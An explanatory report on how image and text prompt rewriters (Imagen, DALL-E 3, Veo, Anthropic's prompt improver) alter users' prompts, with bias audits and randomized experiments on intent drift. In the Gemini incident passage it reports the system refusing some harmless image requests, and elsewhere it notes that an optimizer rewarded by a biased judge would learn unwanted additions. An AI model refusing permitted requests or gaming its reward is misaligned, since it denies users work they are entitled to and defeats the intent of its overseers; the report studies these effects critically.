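Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a page on the company's Imagen image models, describes a language model that adds detail to the prompt before Imagen generates an image. Developers can turn it off by setting `enhancePrompt` to false. As of August 2026, Google Cloud listed rewriting as on by default for three versions of Imagen 4 and one of Imagen 3.

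Google warns that turning off the rewriter may affect image quality and "how well the output resembles the prompt that you supplied". The second effect could occur, even though the prompt would reach the generator unaltered, if Imagen, like DALL-E 3, handles long descriptions better and is more likely to miss a stated element in a short one. The warning would then concern only what the user explicitly asked for, and Google gives no figures for the effect.

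In the page's example, the original prompt is an 18-word request for a Van Gogh-style oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. Google's sample response contains two images, each with its own rewritten prompt of about 130 to 140 words. One raccoon wears a "finely tailored tuxedo" and the other a "dapper suit". Rewriting the prompt separately for each image is sensible, because a user who dislikes one guess may like another, and Imagen makes four images by default.

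However, both rewrites add a white shirt, a bow tie, a blue, yellow and green background, dramatic light, and the word "whimsical", none of which the user asked for. More samples would not help a user who wanted a solemn raccoon if every rewrite made it whimsical.

Imagen returns the rewritten prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words. Google's documentation page gives no reason for this limit. It hides the rewrites developers may most want to check, because longer prompts usually contain more details that the rewriter could drop or change. Developers can still compare images with the rewriter on and off, but they will not know which words made the difference.

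A 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Turn the prompt rewriter off* describes a rewriter for Veo, Google's video model, that could add "video description, camera motions, transcription, and sound effects". It was on by default for Veo 2, but developers could disable it. A video prompt leaves more details unspecified than a prompt for a still picture, so the rewriter has more to add. Someone who asks for a dog on a beach may have no view about camera movement, but would notice if the camera circled the dog.

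Other providers make rewriting optional. Venice, a commercial service that hosts image models, lets developers request it for individual calls and returns the rewritten prompt alongside the image. If the rewriting fails or the service skips it, Venice uses the original prompt and doesn't return a rewritten one. Developers can therefore learn from Venice's documentation what a missing rewrite means, which they can't do from OpenAI's reference page.

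Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use a rewriter. The Boogu Team aims to translate and not enhance, which implies much less embellishment than OpenAI's wording, "extremely detailed and descriptive". The Boogu Team's Newton poster suggests that the difference may be smaller in practice.

### Anthropic's prompt improver

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a prompt improver that rewrites text prompts only when a developer starts it. It works on prompt templates, which combine fixed instructions with placeholders for text that changes between uses. Anthropic's example is a translation app whose template asks for a Spanish version of whatever text the user enters.

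Anthropic describes four steps:

1. The improver finds any examples in the template and extracts them.
2. It drafts a new template with clear sections, marked by XML tags (labels that show where each part begins and ends).
3. It adds detailed instructions for reasoning through the task step by step.
4. It updates the examples to demonstrate that reasoning.

Developers can watch the steps as they happen and review the result. They can also guide the rewriting by supplying sample inputs with ideal outputs, or complaints about Claude's current answers, such as "summaries are too basic for expert audiences". An image rewriter that receives only the prompt "a frog playing dominoes" has no information about what the user dislikes.

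Most of these additions, such as an instruction to reason in steps, concern procedure rather than content, but they can still give developers something they didn't want. Anthropic warns that the tool's templates produce "longer, more thorough, but slower responses" and suggests simpler prompts where speed or cost matters. Its list of common problems includes reasoning that is too verbose and steps that don't suit the developer's needs. For both, it advises developers to edit or add to the instructions, which they can do because they have the text.

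Anthropic's 2024 announcement, *Improve your prompts in the developer console*, reports that accuracy on a multilabel classification test rose by 30% and that adherence to a word count in a summarization task rose to 100%. According to brief footnotes, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, took the first test by matching article titles to sentences drawn at random from 500 Wikipedia articles. In the second, Claude summarized ten Wikipedia articles within a set range of words.

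The announcement includes neither the prompts nor the starting scores, so "30%" could mean, for example, a rise from 50% to 65% or from 50% to 80%. Ten articles is also a small sample. A prompt that produced the right length only three times in four would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

Even so, the results give some evidence that added structure and reasoning can help a model do what the prompt asks. Both tests have a correct answer, and the word limit is clearly part of the stated intent. Neither test covers the trade-off Anthropic warns about, of accuracy against length and speed. They also leave out tasks where the developer's wishes are partly unstated, which are the most prone to drift.

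### Who starts the rewriting, and who checks it

Google offers prompt rewriting for the same Imagen models both with and without review by the developer. In the web console, a developer can click "Help me write", read and edit the enhanced prompt, and then insert it. The API rewrites prompts by default, without the developer's approval. The added details could be the same in both cases, but in the console the developer can delete unwanted ones before Imagen generates the image.

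Reviewing a rewritten prompt has limits, because the reviewer has to read 130 words about a raccoon and work out which of them matter. The reviewer may also not be the person whose wishes count. A developer who approves an improved template in Anthropic's console approves it for everyone who later uses the app, and those users may never see it.

| System | Rewrites by default? | Can the developer see the rewritten prompt? | Documented way to avoid it |
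|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API (retired May 2026) | Yes | Yes | No switch; a preface could ask for minimal change |
| GPT Image through a chat model | Yes | Yes | None among the tool's options |
| GPT Image called directly | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Google Imagen 3 and 4 (listed versions) | Yes | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | A setting |
| Google Veo 2 (2025 documentation) | Yes | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | A setting |
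| Venice | No | Yes | Don't request it |
| Anthropic's prompt improver | No | Yes, and can edit it | Don't run it |

Developers' documents can establish defaults and intentions like these, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the rewriting goes wrong. OpenAI scored several versions of its DALL-E 3 rewriter against its own idea of correct behaviour. It launched a version that scored 64.0 rather than one with a second rewriting model that scored 77.1, partly because the simpler version was faster. But OpenAI describes the scores as meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 does not mean that 36% of rewrites were wrong. In the system card, it says only that the potato kings and similar cases happened "at times". The rewrites in the raccoon and otter examples kept every element the user stated, but Google and OpenAI picked those examples themselves.

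## Reports, logs and incidents from products in use

People mostly post a rewritten prompt when it has annoyed or amused them, so users' examples tend to make rewriting look worse than the examples in developers' documentation do. In *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported sending DALL-E 3 the prompt "images of ducks". The rewriter expanded it to six sentences about "charming waterfowls" with varied plumage swimming, preening and playing on a serene lake or pond, with reeds and sparkling sunlight. The word "images" may have meant several separate pictures, but the rewritten prompt describes a single scene.

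The developer then sent "images of toys" three times. All three rewrites included building blocks and a soft toy. Two put the toys in a child's playroom, and the third laid them out on a light-coloured surface. Someone who needed a plain picture for a shop catalogue might have been happy with only the third.

The developer wrote that expansion did no harm when the rewritten prompts were better, but objected that developers had to opt out of it instead of opting in. Another developer in the thread already used a language model to expand descriptions such as "Male Orc Warrior" for a games website, and liked having control over that step. OpenAI's rewriter would have rewritten those expanded descriptions too. A workaround suggested in the thread was to use prompt wording that asks for less rewriting, but the sunflower thread showed that this did not always work.

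These reports are better evidence than most product complaints because OpenAI returned the rewritten prompt, so developers could post it with the original for others to compare. They show that DALL-E 3's rewriter could expand a three-word prompt into a description of a landscape, but not how often users disliked the result, since nobody counted the developers who were pleased with it.

*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, collects several second-hand complaints about the people in generated images. In July 2022, a user making storyboards found that a character's ethnicity changed from one image to the next. In January 2024, a developer asked DALL-E 3 for a girl named Kate cooking with friends. The rewriter gave the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern identities, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could stay unspecified. In September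 2025, a user of Adobe's image generator Firefly complained of unwanted demographic mixtures in historical illustrations, despite explicit instructions. If accurate, the Firefly complaint is the most serious, because the user had stated what they wanted. But without a rewritten prompt to read, we can't tell whether a rewriter or the generator was at fault.

### The Gemini incident of February 2024

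In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot app generate images of people. Within three weeks, pictures from the app had gone viral. Gizmodo (2024) describes images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as apparent refusals to draw white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google paused the feature on a Thursday and published an explanation the next day.

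Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may want variety. He said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model also became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts. He added that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture.

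Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of. It could have been further training, an instruction to the chatbot, words added to each prompt, or some combination. The claim that Gemini added words to prompts comes from outside the company. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) blame errors of this kind on "diversity interventions", which are phrases in the prompt that call for varied race or gender. Their evidence is users' posts about a commercial system they don't name, and they had not inspected its prompts.

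The inference is reasonable because OpenAI has described making similar edits for DALL-E 3, and Google documents a rewriter for Imagen, the family of models that drew Gemini's pictures. However, that rewriter is part of a service for developers, and its documentation lists later versions of Imagen than the one Gemini used. Google also describes it as adding detail and doesn't mention demographics. The incident is strong evidence that a demographic adjustment can override what a prompt implies, but only weak evidence about rewriting. We also can't estimate an error rate from it, because the pictures that spread were the most startling ones.

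### When the prompt doesn't say who should appear

The developer wanted Kate's friends left unspecified. The prompt could leave them that way, but a photograph of children has to show some skin colour, and if the prompt isn't edited, the generator's default determines which.

Those defaults are still heavily skewed. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) requested photorealistic images of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", generating 400 images per prompt from each of two commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Face-analysis software classed 70.6% of the people in OpenAI's images as men and 93.7% of those in Google's as women. It classed about 96% of the people from each system as white, though that label may cover a fairly wide range of skin tones, because the study also measured darker skin in Google's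 images than in OpenAI's.

With GPT Image 1.5, "a human being" produced men 99.2% of the time, while "someone" produced men only 27.5% of the time. A rewriter that replaced one phrase with the other would only be paraphrasing, but it would change who appears in most of the pictures. Balestrio tested the systems from outside, so the figures describe whole products and may already include the effects of hidden rewriting.

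Generators also differ a lot in the gender and race of the people they depict, so a prompt edit that corrects one generator could overcorrect another. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, human raters classified 1,200 images of American hospital executives, 400 from each of three generators. DALL-E's executives were 86.5% men and 94.5% white, Midjourney's were 69.5% men and 75.0% white, and Imagen's were 50.3% men and 51.5% white.

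*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) had four language models rewrite prompts about jobs for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open-weight generator, which made the images more balanced by gender, ethnicity, age and disability. With Llama as the rewriter, seven job prompts still produced no images of the underrepresented gender, compared with two for Mistral, one for ChatGPT and none for Claude. ChatGPT and Claude did better partly because they described visible features, while the weaker rewriters often just inserted the word "diverse". Sometimes none of the four predicted which way the generator would be biased.

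A blanket instruction can backfire. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied eight open-weight image generators. In four of them, the prompt first goes through a language model that follows a built-in instruction. This is close to rewriting, but the language model passes on numbers instead of text, so there is no rewritten prompt to read. When the researchers decoded the numbers into words, they found gendered terms that were not in the original prompts. The demographic attributes in the decoded text matched those in the images 64% of the time.

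The study scored bias from 0, for an even spread across groups, to 1. For two of these generators, it compared several instructions on prompts that named only an occupation:

| Instruction to the language model | Bias score, Qwen-Image | Bias score, SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction for every prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
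| A fairness instruction written for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the default instruction barely changes the score, so the instruction accounts for very little of the skew. The four generators that use a language model were more skewed on average than the four that don't, but the two groups also differ in training and size. Even the least skewed result is far from an even spread.

Park and colleagues also tried rewriting the user's prompt to improve fairness, which hardly helped. One rewrite turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings". The word "diverse" describes the settings, not the professional, and a picture of a nurse would now fit the prompt even though the user asked for a doctor.

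Demographic balance is also a property of a set of pictures, but a user often wants only one. Popular AI reports that Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben described instructions, extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023, to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone the following month. Under such a rule, a user who asks for a doctor gets one person of more or less random ancestry, who is no more likely to be the doctor they had in mind. The rule does change which users have to specify ancestry. With a white default, users who want a Black doctor must say so every time, while those who want a white doctor can leave it out.

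*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a rewriter that lets the user choose a scope, such as the United States or the world. The language model then looks up demographic figures for that scope and splits "a doctor" into separate prompts in matching proportions. For "a happy person", where no such statistics exist, the model is supposed to supply none. The system also saves the original prompt with the rewrites and their sources, so an auditor can check what changed. Choosing a scope makes part of the user's unstated intent explicit, but it requires an extra step from the user.

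### When history settles who should appear

Wan and colleagues tested how adding a request for diversity to an image prompt affects the accuracy of pictures of historical events. They compiled 756 cases, each pairing an event with a group of participants, and used Wikipedia to label the participants' race or gender. They generated images with and without phrases such as "from diverse racial groups" in the prompt. Software classified each face, and images scored points for every racial or gender group whose presence or absence matched the labels.

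DALL-E 3's accuracy on race fell from 64.9% to between 56% and 57% when either of two phrases was added to the prompt. Its accuracy on gender fell from 78.4% to about 70% with one phrase and 72% with the other. The phrases made the images more diverse in 54.7% of the race cases, and accuracy also dropped in nearly two thirds of those.

The researchers wrote these phrases themselves, so the experiment shows the effect of such an edit, not how often products make one. The DALL-E 3 baseline of 64.9% also already included OpenAI's edits, which complicates the comparison. Stable Diffusion 2, which has no built-in rewriter, fell by less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one phrase and 58.6% with the other.

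When a language model first retrieved facts about the participants and added them to the prompt, DALL-E 3's accuracy for race rose to between 68% and 70%, above the baseline, even with the diversity phrase still in place. Here the missing detail had a correct answer that a rewriter could look up, unlike the appearance of Kate's friends.

### An audit of 1,030 rewritten prompts

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) is the largest comparison of original and rewritten prompts for demographic content. Alsudais prompted DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for images of people from 206 countries doing each of five everyday activities. DALL-E 3 returned a rewritten prompt with each of its 1,030 images, while Gemini returned no rewritten prompts.

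The DALL-E 3 rewriter often added the word "traditional". For a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, the rewritten prompt dressed them in traditional Saudi attire and had them prepare a traditional dish in a kitchen with geometric patterns. How often the word appeared depended heavily on the activity:

| Activity | Rewritten prompts containing "traditional" (DALL-E 3) | Images with traditional clothing (both generators) |
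|---|---|---|
| Cooking a meal at home | 88.5% | 44.7% |
| Drinking coffee in a coffee shop | 31.5% | 42.5% |
| Jogging | 10.1% | 19.4% |
| Playing soccer in a park | 4.3% | 23.3% |
| Working on a laptop at home | 1.0% | 12.1% |

The rewritten prompt contained the word "traditional" for 50.3% of the DALL-E 3 images that showed traditional clothing and 16.6% of those that didn't. Working back from these percentages, people wore traditional clothing in about 58% of the images whose rewritten prompt contained the word and in about 21% of the rest.

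That is a strong association, but the rewriter may not be responsible for all of it. The word sometimes describes the food or the kitchen. Both the word and the clothing were also more common with cooking prompts, so some of the gap may reflect the activity. Half of DALL-E 3's images with traditional clothing came from rewritten prompts that didn't contain the word. This suggests that the generator also tends to add such clothing itself, though the rewriter could have described the clothing in other terms. The study didn't test prompts sent to the generator unchanged, so it can't separate the two causes. Gemini 3 Pro's figure was 25.7%, against 31.1% for DALL-E 3, but this comparison doesn't isolate the rewriter's effect because Gemini 3 Pro may rewrite prompts too.

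Whether adding traditional dress counts as drift depends on the picture. Some users who name a country probably want the image to reflect it, and they might like traditional dress in a dinner scene. It is harder to defend on joggers. One rewritten soccer prompt specified players "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the generator produced traditional clothes that were impractical for the game. Traditional clothing also appeared more often for some regions than others. Across both generators and all five activities, it appeared in 70.4% of images of people from the Middle East and North Africa.

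Automatic scoring would not have caught the problem. Alsudais had three programs rate how well each image matched the original prompt, and on average all three gave higher scores to images with traditional clothing. For DALL-E 3's images, GPT-4.1 mini gave an average of 75.7 out of 100 with such clothing and 67.6 without. When Alsudais removed the country's name from the prompt, the preference disappeared or reversed for two of the three programs. A prompt optimizer that used one of these scores as its reward would learn to add traditional clothing when the user named certain countries, even if the user had asked for a picture of someone jogging.

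### How people edit their own prompts

Logs include many users who never complain, so they avoid the selection bias of forum posts. But they don't record why users acted as they did, and the public logs come from generators that ran prompts as typed. These logs can still show what people change when they revise their own prompts, which is useful to compare with what an automatic rewriter changes.

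In *Collaborative Generative AI*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made that comparison with DiffusionDB, the log that Zhan and colleagues also used. They grouped similar prompts by the same user into about 100,000 sequences, averaging 6.9 edits each. They gave eight of OpenAI's GPT models only the first prompt of a sequence and asked for one revision. They also gave the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models 16 examples of other users' first and last prompts.

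| Who edited | Inserted words | Deleted words | Reordered words | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.9% | 21.1% | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-2 (largest) | 95.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3 (smallest) | 36.5% | 14.9% | 2.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.5% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 25.3% |

Deletions made up about five times as large a share of people's edits as of GPT-3.5's. The sunflower developer was evidently not unusual in wanting a simpler picture, and a rewriter that mostly inserts words can't make that kind of revision.

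Users also replaced the subject of the image. One kept a long description of an art nouveau portrait almost unchanged while changing the sitter from Spider-Gwen to Spider-Man, Boba Fett, Darth Maul, the Punisher and Wolverine. Another began with "a bottle filled with dreams" and ended with "a hamburger in the bottle". GPT-3.5's rewrite, "a bottle of colorful dreams", added vibrant colours, surrealism and magical realism, which was a sensible elaboration of the first prompt but moved away from the user's final one. GPT-3.5 did better with a user who wanted an illustration of guns and roses. It added vivid colours and "concept art", and the user's final prompt was also more ornate, though the illustration had become a mural.

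The smallest GPT-3 model matched people's mix of edits almost exactly, but its edits could still be poor. For example, it changed the guns-and-roses prompt to "funky 8 0s eurobeat, album cover", which removed both the guns and the roses.

Zhu and colleagues also generated images from the revised prompts and compared them with the last image in the user's sequence. These images tended to be slightly less similar to it than the image from the user's own first prompt, which scored 71.7 on average. The images from GPT-3.5's revisions scored 68.8, and none of the eight models reached 70. Part of the gap may be due to the researchers using their own random seeds for the new images. Similarity was lowest where the user had replaced words between the first prompt and the last. The researchers conclude that the models are better at adjusting modifiers, such as style and lighting, than at predicting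 a change of subject.

The paper's more favourable estimate is that adopting a model's edit could save users 20% to 30% of their remaining edits. The researchers found the image in each sequence that most resembled the model's and counted the edits after it. Some image always comes closest, even when the resemblance is poor, so the estimate is probably too high. Paid raters compared 200 of each model's edits with users' edits and were almost evenly split, judging GPT-3.5's edit more effective 39.6% of the time and the user's 38.8%. The raters were judging other people's prompts and could not know what image each user wanted.

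The result bears on drift because a rewriter can help most with style and lighting, and also adds most freely there, while the subject has to come from the user. An elaborate rewrite of an early prompt adds detail to an idea the user may be about to drop. Failing to predict a change of subject is not in itself intent drift, because the user may not have thought of the hamburger until several pictures later.

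These models are old. The newest language model was GPT-3.5, and the image generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose users commonly added strings of style terms that current generators may not need. The comparison is also uneven, because people were reacting to pictures, which the models never saw. Huang and colleagues found in tests that newer rewriters do sometimes delete parts of a prompt.

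## Randomized experiments on rewritten and verbatim prompts

To find out how a rewriter changes what people get from a generator, researchers have to randomly assign them to use the generator with or without it. Complaints and logs don't include this comparison. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran two such experiments with DALL-E 3 and analysed the work of 3,750 participants. Rewriting removed an estimated 58% of DALL-E 3's improvement over DALL-E 2 in the first experiment and made no detectable difference in the second.

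The study was mainly about how people change their prompts when a generator improves, which is why it includes DALL-E 2. The researchers describe the group with rewriting as a secondary, diagnostic condition. Microsoft, which sold DALL-E 3 through Azure, helped fund the work and employs two of the authors. A third author is a visiting researcher at OpenAI. The first result is unfavourable to a product both companies sold, so there is little reason to suspect these ties shaped it.

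### One design, two tasks

Both experiments recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person used a page that looked like ChatGPT and was connected to one of three systems, chosen at random:

- DALL-E 2, which ran the prompt as typed
- DALL-E 3 with OpenAI's default rewriting by GPT-4
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden preface that asked GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone (the verbatim condition)

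Participants did not know which system they were using, or that anything might rewrite their prompts. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone who finished earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. The systems had no memory, so each prompt had to stand on its own, and the researchers told participants this in advance. The analysis used each person's first ten prompts.

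GPT-4 changed 59% of the prompts in the verbatim condition, even though the researchers used a slightly adapted version of OpenAI's "use it AS-IS" preface. On a text-matching score that ignores word order and gives 100 to identical texts, original and rewritten prompts scored 77 on average in the verbatim condition and 44 under default rewriting. The experiments therefore compare heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, so they probably understate any harm or benefit of rewriting relative to leaving every prompt untouched.

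Both DALL-E 3 groups used the "natural" style setting, so OpenAI's "vivid" default played no part in the results.

### Copying a picture

In December 2023, 1,893 participants tried to reproduce a target image as closely as they could. The 15 targets came from business and marketing, graphic design, and architectural photography. One showed a woman in a surgical mask and black gloves holding a red basket of groceries. Another was a mostly white abstract painting with crossed red and blue lines.

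This task avoids the main difficulty in judging additions, which is knowing what the user wanted. With the sunflower and the bees, nobody could tell from the prompt whether the developer wanted clouds. Here the researchers supplied the target, so they knew every detail each participant wanted, including those the participant forgot to mention or could not put into words. A cloud added by GPT-4 was a mistake unless the target had one.

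The researchers scored the copies using CLIP, a neural network trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. The similarity score treats the target's list and the copy's list as arrows in a space with many dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their scores to even out random variation.

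Participants with verbatim DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2. Participants with rewriting scored only 0.0069 higher. The share of the improvement lost to rewriting was therefore

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 = 0.58

Jahani and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76% for this loss, which is narrower than their other figures suggest. The interval and p-value they report for the two gains imply a standard error of about 0.003 for each. If the three groups' averages are about equally precise, a rough calculation from those standard errors puts the loss between about 20% and 95%. Rewriting still clearly hurt, but a loss of more than half is less certain than the published interval implies.

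Verbatim DALL-E 3 outscored DALL-E 2 by only about 0.19 standard deviations, and rewriting removed about 0.11 of that. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen verbatim attempt would score higher than a randomly chosen attempt with rewriting, at the same target, about 53 times in 100. A user comparing two pictures would not notice this difference, but someone who made thousands of images might.

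The direction of the result was the same in other analyses. The researchers repeated their tests with DreamSim, a measure built to track how people judge visual similarity. With either measure, the verbatim group did better than the group with rewriting on first attempts, on the average attempt and on each person's best attempt. In these simpler tests, the group with rewriting did not significantly beat even the DALL-E 2 group on first or average attempts. It did on best attempts, which matter in practice because people usually keep one picture and discard the rest.

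Rewriting may have widened the differences between people, although one might expect it to narrow them by helping weak prompt writers most. After adjustment for the difficulty of each target, participants' scores varied more with rewriting than in the verbatim condition. The spread of unadjusted scores did not differ significantly, so this finding is weaker than the drop in the average.

### Why added detail hurt

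Detail itself was not the problem with the rewritten prompts. Participants whose prompts went to DALL-E 3 verbatim wrote prompts 24% longer than the DALL-E 2 group did, and the gap grew over successive attempts. The proportion of nouns and adjectives stayed about the same, so the extra words were probably descriptive.

To see whether these longer prompts helped, the researchers ran each group's prompts on the other group's generator. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher when run on DALL-E 3, and prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored a further 0.0079 higher there. So about half of the improvement came from the better generator and about half from the way people had adapted their prompts to it. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 did not score significantly higher than those written for DALL-E 2, presumably because the older generator could not use the extra information.

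Added detail helped when it came from people, who could see the target, and hurt when it came from GPT-4, which could see only the prompt. For example, one participant whose target was the abstract painting asked for red and blue splatter, "but not too much", and a rewriter that has never seen the painting can only guess how much that is.

A side test suggests that GPT-4 was able to write good prompts for this task but lacked information about the target image. The researchers showed each target to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked it to write a prompt to recreate it. On the easiest target, its prompts produced images with an average similarity of 0.944, compared with 0.892 for participants. On the hardest target for each, GPT-4V averaged 0.734 and participants averaged 0.669. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4V because the participants' averages include their early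 attempts, but GPT-4V still wrote good prompts once it had seen the target.

The group with rewriting gained 0.0069, slightly less than the 0.0084 gained when DALL-E 3 drew DALL-E 2 users' prompts verbatim, but the difference is well within the noise. People who had ten tries at DALL-E 3 through a rewriter therefore did about as well as people who wrote their prompts without ever using DALL-E 3.

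The researchers read through rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that did not suit copying. They give no counts, so we can't say how much of the loss came from additions rather than omissions or contradictions.

### Designing a logo

The second experiment ran on 30 June and 1 July 2025, with 1,857 participants in the final analysis. Each participant saw a short brief from an invented client instead of a picture. One brief came from Green Pine Brewery, a family business in Vermont that wanted a logo for its beer labels, merchandise and digital marketing. The logo had to include a pine tree, hops and barley, and everything else was up to the participant.

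With no target to compare against, the researchers had a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, look at two logos for the same brief and choose the one that better met the client's requirements. It made nearly 21 million such comparisons. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into scores, to give every logo a strength, β. The model sets the probability that logo *i* beats logo *j* at

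exp(β*ᵢ*) / (exp(β*ᵢ*) + exp(β*ⱼ*))

Two logos of equal strength each win half the time, and the stronger logo wins more often as the gap grows.

Compared with DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 raised average strength by 0.8075 with verbatim prompts and by 0.8337 with rewritten ones. By the formula, a logo of average strength from either DALL-E 3 group would beat an average DALL-E 2 logo about 70% of the time. The gain was 3.2% larger with rewriting than without it, with a 95% interval from −5.6% to 12.1% (*p* = 0.44).

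This means that the average logo made with rewriting would beat the average verbatim logo 50.7% of the time in a direct contest, with an interval from 48.9% to 52.4%. The data are compatible with no effect, but they make a loss anywhere near as large as the one in the copying experiment unlikely. In the abstract, Jahani and colleagues write that rewriting "can modestly improve performance" when it suits the task. In the results section, they call the difference statistically non-significant, which is the safer description.

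The scores depend heavily on the judge model. The researchers tried to check it against human ratings of about 19,000 pairs of logos, but the raters often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, frequently fell below 0.6 for individual briefs and was near zero or negative for several. The researchers concluded that the task is inherently subjective and kept the judge model's scores as a reasonable proxy.

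That choice is practical, but it applies one taste to every logo. The average could hide gains for some people and losses for others, as in the invented example of users who all typed the same short prompt.

The judge also had no record of what the participant was trying to make, only the client's brief and two images. If a participant wanted a plain line drawing of a pine tree with a little barley but received an ornate crest, and the judge rated the crest just as highly, the experiment would record no harm even though the rewriter had replaced the participant's idea. The copying experiment could detect that kind of replacement, while the logo experiment could only show whether the substitute was as good by the judge's standard.

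### Does the kind of task explain the difference?

Jahani and colleagues explain the two results by the structure of the tasks. Copying is a fixed-target task ("bounded", in their terms), in which one output is right and any embellishment leads away from it. Designing a logo is open-ended ("unbounded"), so many outputs would be good and an embellishment may introduce a useful idea. Elaborating would therefore harm copying but do little or no harm to logo design.

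The explanation is plausible because most details a rewriter might add are at least acceptable for an open brief, but very few are correct for a fixed target. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two tasks, and the experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2023 | June and July 2025 |
| Participants who reported no earlier use of GPT | 31% | 10% |
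| Score | Similarity to the target, by CLIP | Wins against other logos, by GPT-4.1 nano |
| Images scored per prompt | 10 | 1 |
| Gain from running DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.748 |
| Further gain from prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0079 | 0.0577 (not significant) |
| Total gain over DALL-E 2, verbatim | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Total gain over DALL-E 2, with rewriting | 0.0069 | 0.8337 |

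(The two columns use different scales, so the gains can only be compared within a column.)

Eighteen months passed between the experiments, and OpenAI could have changed the GPT-4 rewriter in that time. The second group of participants also had more experience with this kind of system. The logos were judged by another OpenAI language model, which may have been biased toward the kind of elaboration that OpenAI's language models tend to write. This bias is speculative, but a test of rewriting would ideally use a judge unrelated to the rewriter.

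The row on prompts written for DALL-E 3 suggests another explanation. In the logo task, people again wrote prompts about 25% longer for DALL-E 3, but this time their changes accounted for only about 7% of the total gain, and even that could be chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the better generator, so neither the participants' rewording nor GPT-4's made much difference. Rewriting may have done no harm because embellishment suits creative work, as the researchers suggest, or because the wording hardly affected the score. A judge model that scored pictures mainly on whether they included a pine tree, hops and barley, and then on how well they were drawn, would produce this pattern. Jahani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe the mechanism directly.

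A cleaner experiment would use one task, one date and one measure, and vary only how definite the goal is. For example, half the participants could receive the brewery's brief, and the other half the same brief with a finished logo that the client wants to match.

The distinction is still useful as long as we apply it to what the user wants at a given moment rather than to the type of work. A person designing a logo may start out open to anything but, after seeing a version with a good pine tree, may want exactly that logo with smaller lettering, which is close to a fixed target. A rewriter that receives only the text often can't tell which situation applies.

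Earlier versions of the research contain only the copying experiment. *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, by Jahani, Manning and colleagues, is one such version. Another is an earlier abstract under the current title, in which Jahani and colleagues report that rewriting "erased 58%" of the improvement. Readers who know the study only from these versions will have seen the loss but not the logo result.

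Both experiments also tested only one generator, which OpenAI has since retired, and a rewriter whose published instructions called for extreme detail. A more restrained rewriter might have damaged the copies less.

### Learning to prompt through a hidden rewriter

People learn to use an image generator by trial and error. They change some words, look at the new picture and decide whether the change helped. A hidden rewriter interferes with their ability to connect the words with the result.

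Suppose a participant copying the masked woman notices that her gloves are missing, adds "black gloves" to the prompt and tries again. If the prompt is sent unchanged, the new picture differs from the last because of the added words and the generator's random noise. If GPT-4 rewrites the prompt, the picture may also differ because GPT-4 writes a new description each time. The woman may now be standing in a brightly lit supermarket that neither the participant nor the previous rewrite mentioned. The participant can't see the new description, so they may wrongly conclude that "black gloves" changed the setting or that the generator is ignoring the rest of the prompt.

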